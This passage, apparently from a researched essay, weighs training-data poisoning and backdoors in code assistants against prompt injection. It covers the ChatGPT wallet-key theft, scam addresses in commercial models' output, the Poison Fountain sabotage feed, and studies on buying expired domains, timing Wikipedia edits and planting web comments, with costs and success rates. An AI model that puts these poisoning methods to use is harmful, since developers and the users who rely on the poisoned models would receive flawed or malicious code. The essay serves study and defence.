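That reach matters little if the backdoor rarely works. Suppose developers run ten million sessions a day with a model, and one session in 100,000 contains the trigger. At the 50.9% single-try success rate that Hu's team measured for file paths in its largest model, the attacker would get about 51 successes a day. But reaching that rate took about 500,000 planted documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare trigger, the rate was 0.07%, which would give the attacker about one success every two weeks. Injection can also reach many people,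 since one bug report led to some 4,000 downloads of the altered Cline.

A backdoor with a rare trigger has another drawback for an attacker, because anyone who can put the trigger where the agent will read it could usually plant an instruction there instead. The backdoor would then help mainly when a filter blocks suspicious instructions.

The choice between planting instructions and poisoning training data therefore depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants passwords this week has little reason to wait for a company to train a new model. Poisoning makes more sense for a patient attacker who wants small flaws in the code of an organisation whose files he can't reach, particularly if that organisation screens what its agents read. Better defences against injection would make poisoning more attractive.

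The ease of injection is also a weaker reason to dismiss the attacks that Minnich and colleagues discuss, in which someone distributes a poisoned dataset or an altered model. An attacker who supplies the model doesn't need to get thousands of pages past a crawler or wait for another company to train on them. The backdoor is ready as soon as a customer downloads the model, and checking the agent's files doesn't remove it.

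## Whether deployed assistants have been poisoned

Published evidence doesn't establish the common claim that poisoned training data has affected GitHub Copilot. Schuster's and Aghakhani's teams poisoned models they had trained themselves and did not alter Copilot's training data. Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot and found plenty of insecure code in its output, but ordinary mistakes in public code are enough to explain this. GitHub's decision to train on users' sessions may have opened a new route for poisoning in April 2026, but that doesn't show that an attack has occurred.

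The claim could still be true, since outsiders can't inspect Copilot's training data. There is more evidence about other assistants, and the best-known case involves ChatGPT.

### A theft blamed on poisoned data

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader reported losing about $2,500 after running a script that ChatGPT had written to buy tokens from pump.fun, a trading site on the Solana blockchain. The script sent his wallet's private key, which gives complete control of the money, to a thief's web address, and the thief emptied the wallet within half an hour. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) examined the conversation in *Scam2Prompt*. Pump.fun offered no official way for programs to trade, so there was little legitimate documentation to compete with the thief's, which contained the same keywords as the trader's request. The script didn't work at first, and the victim went through several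 rounds of debugging without noticing where his key was going.

heise online's *ChatGPT* attributes the theft to "data poisoning" in the training data, and Chen and colleagues also present it as an example of what models absorb in training. Live search is a better explanation. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the victim's screenshot shows a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had just searched the web. The dates fit this too. The thief's domain was two months old, while GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. If the victim was using GPT-4o, the model's data ended about eleven months before anyone registered the domain.

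The people behind the fake service may also have been trying to poison training data. Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories that promoted the service. Some of the repositories belonged to invented programmers with photographs and believable coding histories. At least five people had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, and some of those projects showed signs of AI tools such as Cursor. Rashid, writing for the security company Netcraft, calls this a successful effort to poison coding assistants. But these people could have found the repositories themselves, or an assistant could have found them through web search, without any training data being poisoned.

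Other stories about poisoned AI also seem to involve search rather than poisoned training data. The hot-dog claims Schneier wrote about appeared in chatbots' answers within a day, which suggests the chatbots found them through search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that Reddit users got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which also points to search.

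### Scam addresses in commercial models

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues tested models without web search. They had language models turn 28,570 live pages from databases of known scams into ordinary programming requests. Four commercial models then answered about 265,000 of these requests, and three scanning services checked every web address in the code. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address.

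The team kept 1,377 requests on which all four models had failed and gave them to seven newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of malicious addresses, 12.9%, largely because it refused 40% of the requests. The rate was 22.0% for GPT-5 and 47.3% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1.

This is the strongest evidence that hostile text from the web gets into commercial models and comes out in the code they write. The rates are a poor guide to everyday use because each request was designed to lead to a scam page. A quarter of the 1,377 requests named a scam address, which the model could have copied. But GPT-5 also produced malicious addresses for 213 of the 1,035 requests that named none. It may have guessed some of those, since a model that invents package names can also invent a web address from the name of a service, and a scammer may own that address.

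Whether to call this poisoning depends on why the scammers wrote their pages. If they only wanted to fool people, the models picked up bad data by accident. The study did not look for a hidden trigger or test Copilot.

### Poison Fountain

Some people say openly that they want to poison models. Poison Fountain, a project that came to public attention in January 2026, supplies website owners with faulty code and text to feed to AI companies' crawlers. Its organisers agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species" and say they want to damage it. According to Futurism, an unnamed insider told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies. The insider argued that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world, so only "weapons" are left.

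A website owner who joins Poison Fountain sets the server to forward crawlers' requests to the project's feed, which generates a new page each time. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for internet forums, uses hidden links to poisoned pages instead. By default, it also lists those pages in `robots.txt`, a file where site owners ask crawlers not to visit certain pages, so the poison should reach only crawlers that ignore those requests.

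For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from the feed in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. Of the code samples, 66.5% had at least one defect, such as broken logic or misuse of a real library. One program checks whether a list exists and, if it does, replaces it with an empty value. Errors like this are easy to miss because the code is tidy and nearly all of it is syntactically valid.

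The team then ran the code through the public filters used for the StarCoder2 models. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files, and the code that passed was about as faulty as before. Three pipelines for web text kept 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% of Poison Fountain's prose. Most of the losses came from a rule about the share of words that contain letters, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

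Very little of the output has turned up in public data. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages used in many training corpora, stored 14 documents from the feed, ten of them code and all from the developer's own site. The StarCoder2 filters work on files from code repositories, so the 93.6% matters only if somebody uploads the code to one, which a separate tool now automates. Commercial crawlers may have collected far more, but their owners don't publish what they take. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so they can't say whether it does any damage.

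Critics doubt that it will. TechRadar points out that AI companies filter and review their data long before training. In 43 Reddit discussions that made testable claims about such tools, users expected filters to remove the output in 16 and expected it to get through in 11. For code, the results from the public filters suggest that it would get through. But a company can do more than those filters do, by running the code or refusing pages from any site known to serve the feed. It can't easily match the pages against known copies, because almost every page is different.

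The other complaint is that the sabotage could harm people it isn't aimed at. If it worked, programmers would receive the buggy code, and small teams that rely on free archives would probably find it harder to clean their data than the large companies the organisers are targeting. The `robots.txt` warning protects well-behaved crawlers on forums that use the add-on, but Poison Fountain's own feed sends generated text even to a crawler that requests `robots.txt`. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that such methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made junk online. Protesting against that junk by generating an endless supply of pages does seem inconsistent.

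### Scattered errors and a single backdoor

According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project was inspired by research showing that small amounts of poison can work. Much of that research concerns backdoors, and its numbers don't apply to general sabotage. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues all taught the model to write gibberish after the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors have no common trigger or payload.

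In the earlier Harbor example, 100 planted files among 10,000 could teach a model an unsafe setting because they all put it after the same rare comment. If each planted file contained a different mistake, each mistake would make up only 0.01% of the examples, and the model would be very unlikely to write any of them.

A saboteur probably has to spoil a much larger share of the data than an attacker planting a backdoor, and the damage could show up in the developer's tests before release. Sabotage is simpler in that the attacker doesn't need to know who will use the model or what they will type. A backdoor is better for attacking a particular victim and is much harder to discover.

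### Why a lack of reports proves little

Users of a leading assistant might never notice a backdoor, though they would have noticed sabotage that crippled it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests and behaved normally on ordinary requests. A developer who received a planted flaw would probably mistake it for one of the many that assistants produce anyway.

The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that an assistant has no backdoor, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an assistant has a backdoor, and that the public would have heard about it in 5% of such cases. Hearing nothing lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. If the public would have heard in 80% of cases, the chance would fall to about 2%.

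Poisoning is hard to detect even when the training data are open. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In the larger collection, about 4.2 million of 5.6 million domains had at least one changed picture. They looked at a few thousand of them and found nothing malicious. In the smaller collection, one domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. This is some evidence that attackers weren't using the method in 2022, but it isn't evidence about code.

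### Five steps to a real attack

There is no confirmed case to study, so the argument that someone could poison Copilot or a similar assistant rests on five steps: an outsider gets text into the training data, the text survives cleaning, the model learns from it, the effect survives post-training, and a developer or an agent acts on the result. Carlini's team mainly studied the first step. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf et al., July 2026) estimates the odds of the first two and tests the third and fourth on small models.

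| Step | Evidence from real systems | Evidence from simulations and stand-in models | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text gets in | Anyone can publish on GitHub, and Common Crawl stored 14 Poison Fountain documents | Carlini and colleagues measured how much of several datasets an attacker could control | The company collects the attacker's files |
| It survives cleaning | Zhang and colleagues found one page from a crawler trap in the FineWeb corpus | Public filters pass most faulty code and a few planted comments | Private filters are no better |
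| The model learns it | Commercial models write scam addresses, according to Chen and colleagues | Many successful attacks on small models | A rare trigger works in a far larger model |
| It survives post-training | The scam addresses came from finished products | Hu and colleagues saw a backdoor survive, while Graf and colleagues saw a bias mostly fade | Longer commercial training doesn't remove it |
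| Someone acts on it | The ChatGPT user ran the thief's code, though it probably came from search | Developers kept planted code in the study by Oh and colleagues | Users of current tools check no more carefully |

Each of the five steps has some support, but none of these studies followed one piece of poison through all of them in a commercial assistant. The results are also hard to combine, because the researchers added Hu's documents, which are known to work, after filtering, while Poison Fountain's code gets past public filters but has an unknown effect. Zhang and colleagues partly closed this gap by running the files from the TrojanPuzzle attack through the StarCoder2 filters, where their survival rate was at most 3.3 percentage points lower than that of clean versions of the same files.

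The scam addresses come closest to being evidence for the middle of the chain in real products. They are probably an easier case than a backdoor, because scammers repeat an address on many sites and the model only has to recall it.

### Buying old domains and timing edits

Carlini and colleagues found two ways an attacker can be sure of getting poisoned data into a dataset. One works on image collections that are too large or too legally risky to distribute whole. Their makers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and an attacker can buy one and serve different images to everyone who downloads the collection afterward.

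The researchers looked up every domain in ten such collections and checked the price of those for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought several domains from each and logged the requests, sending back only an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misidentified the team's chosen image 60% of the time.

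The other method works on Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on copies of the whole site that Wikipedia makes twice a month, and a bad edit stays in a copy even if someone reverts it a minute later. The copying followed a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article:

*t* ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*′ − *t*₀′),

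where *t*₀ is the start of the new copy, *t*₀′ the start of the previous one, and *t*′ the time the previous one reached the article. If that took five hours last time, it should take about five hours again. Most estimates were within half an hour of the time that the researchers later worked out from the record of edits. About a third of reversions took more than an hour, so some badly timed edits would still get in. The team calculated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. It made no edits to test this, and Wikipedia would probably block an account that tried it on a large scale.

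Someone who wants to poison a code model needs neither trick, because a repository can stay on GitHub until a crawler arrives. The study is relevant here mainly because it shows that attackers can sometimes know in advance that a dataset will include their material.

Both weaknesses have partial fixes. Six of the collections now come with digital fingerprints, so anyone downloading them can reject any picture that has changed. This is safe but discards many usable pictures. In one collection of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or waiting a day for volunteers to catch bad edits.

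### Planting comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues asked what happens to an attacker who owns no websites and just posts comments. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. On their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words. They then applied the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still had one passed every filter. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

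0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, so a program that skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments. The planted text did not lower a page's chances much, since even pages with their original comments passed the filters only 7.2% of the time.

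The real success rate could be much lower. The team posted comments only on its own WordPress test sites, which allowed anonymous comments, while many real sites have spam filters or require an account. The 250 short comments also might not have the same effect as the 250 much longer documents that Souly's team used. The estimate is also for web text, and source code goes through different filters.

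To see whether such comments could change a model, the researchers trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. At 0.1% poison, the largest model preferred the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept a larger share of its bias. Hu's team found the opposite pattern, with a backdoor that worked better in larger models after post-training. The difference may arise because ordinary chat training corrects a preference between brands more readily than a command tied to a rare trigger.
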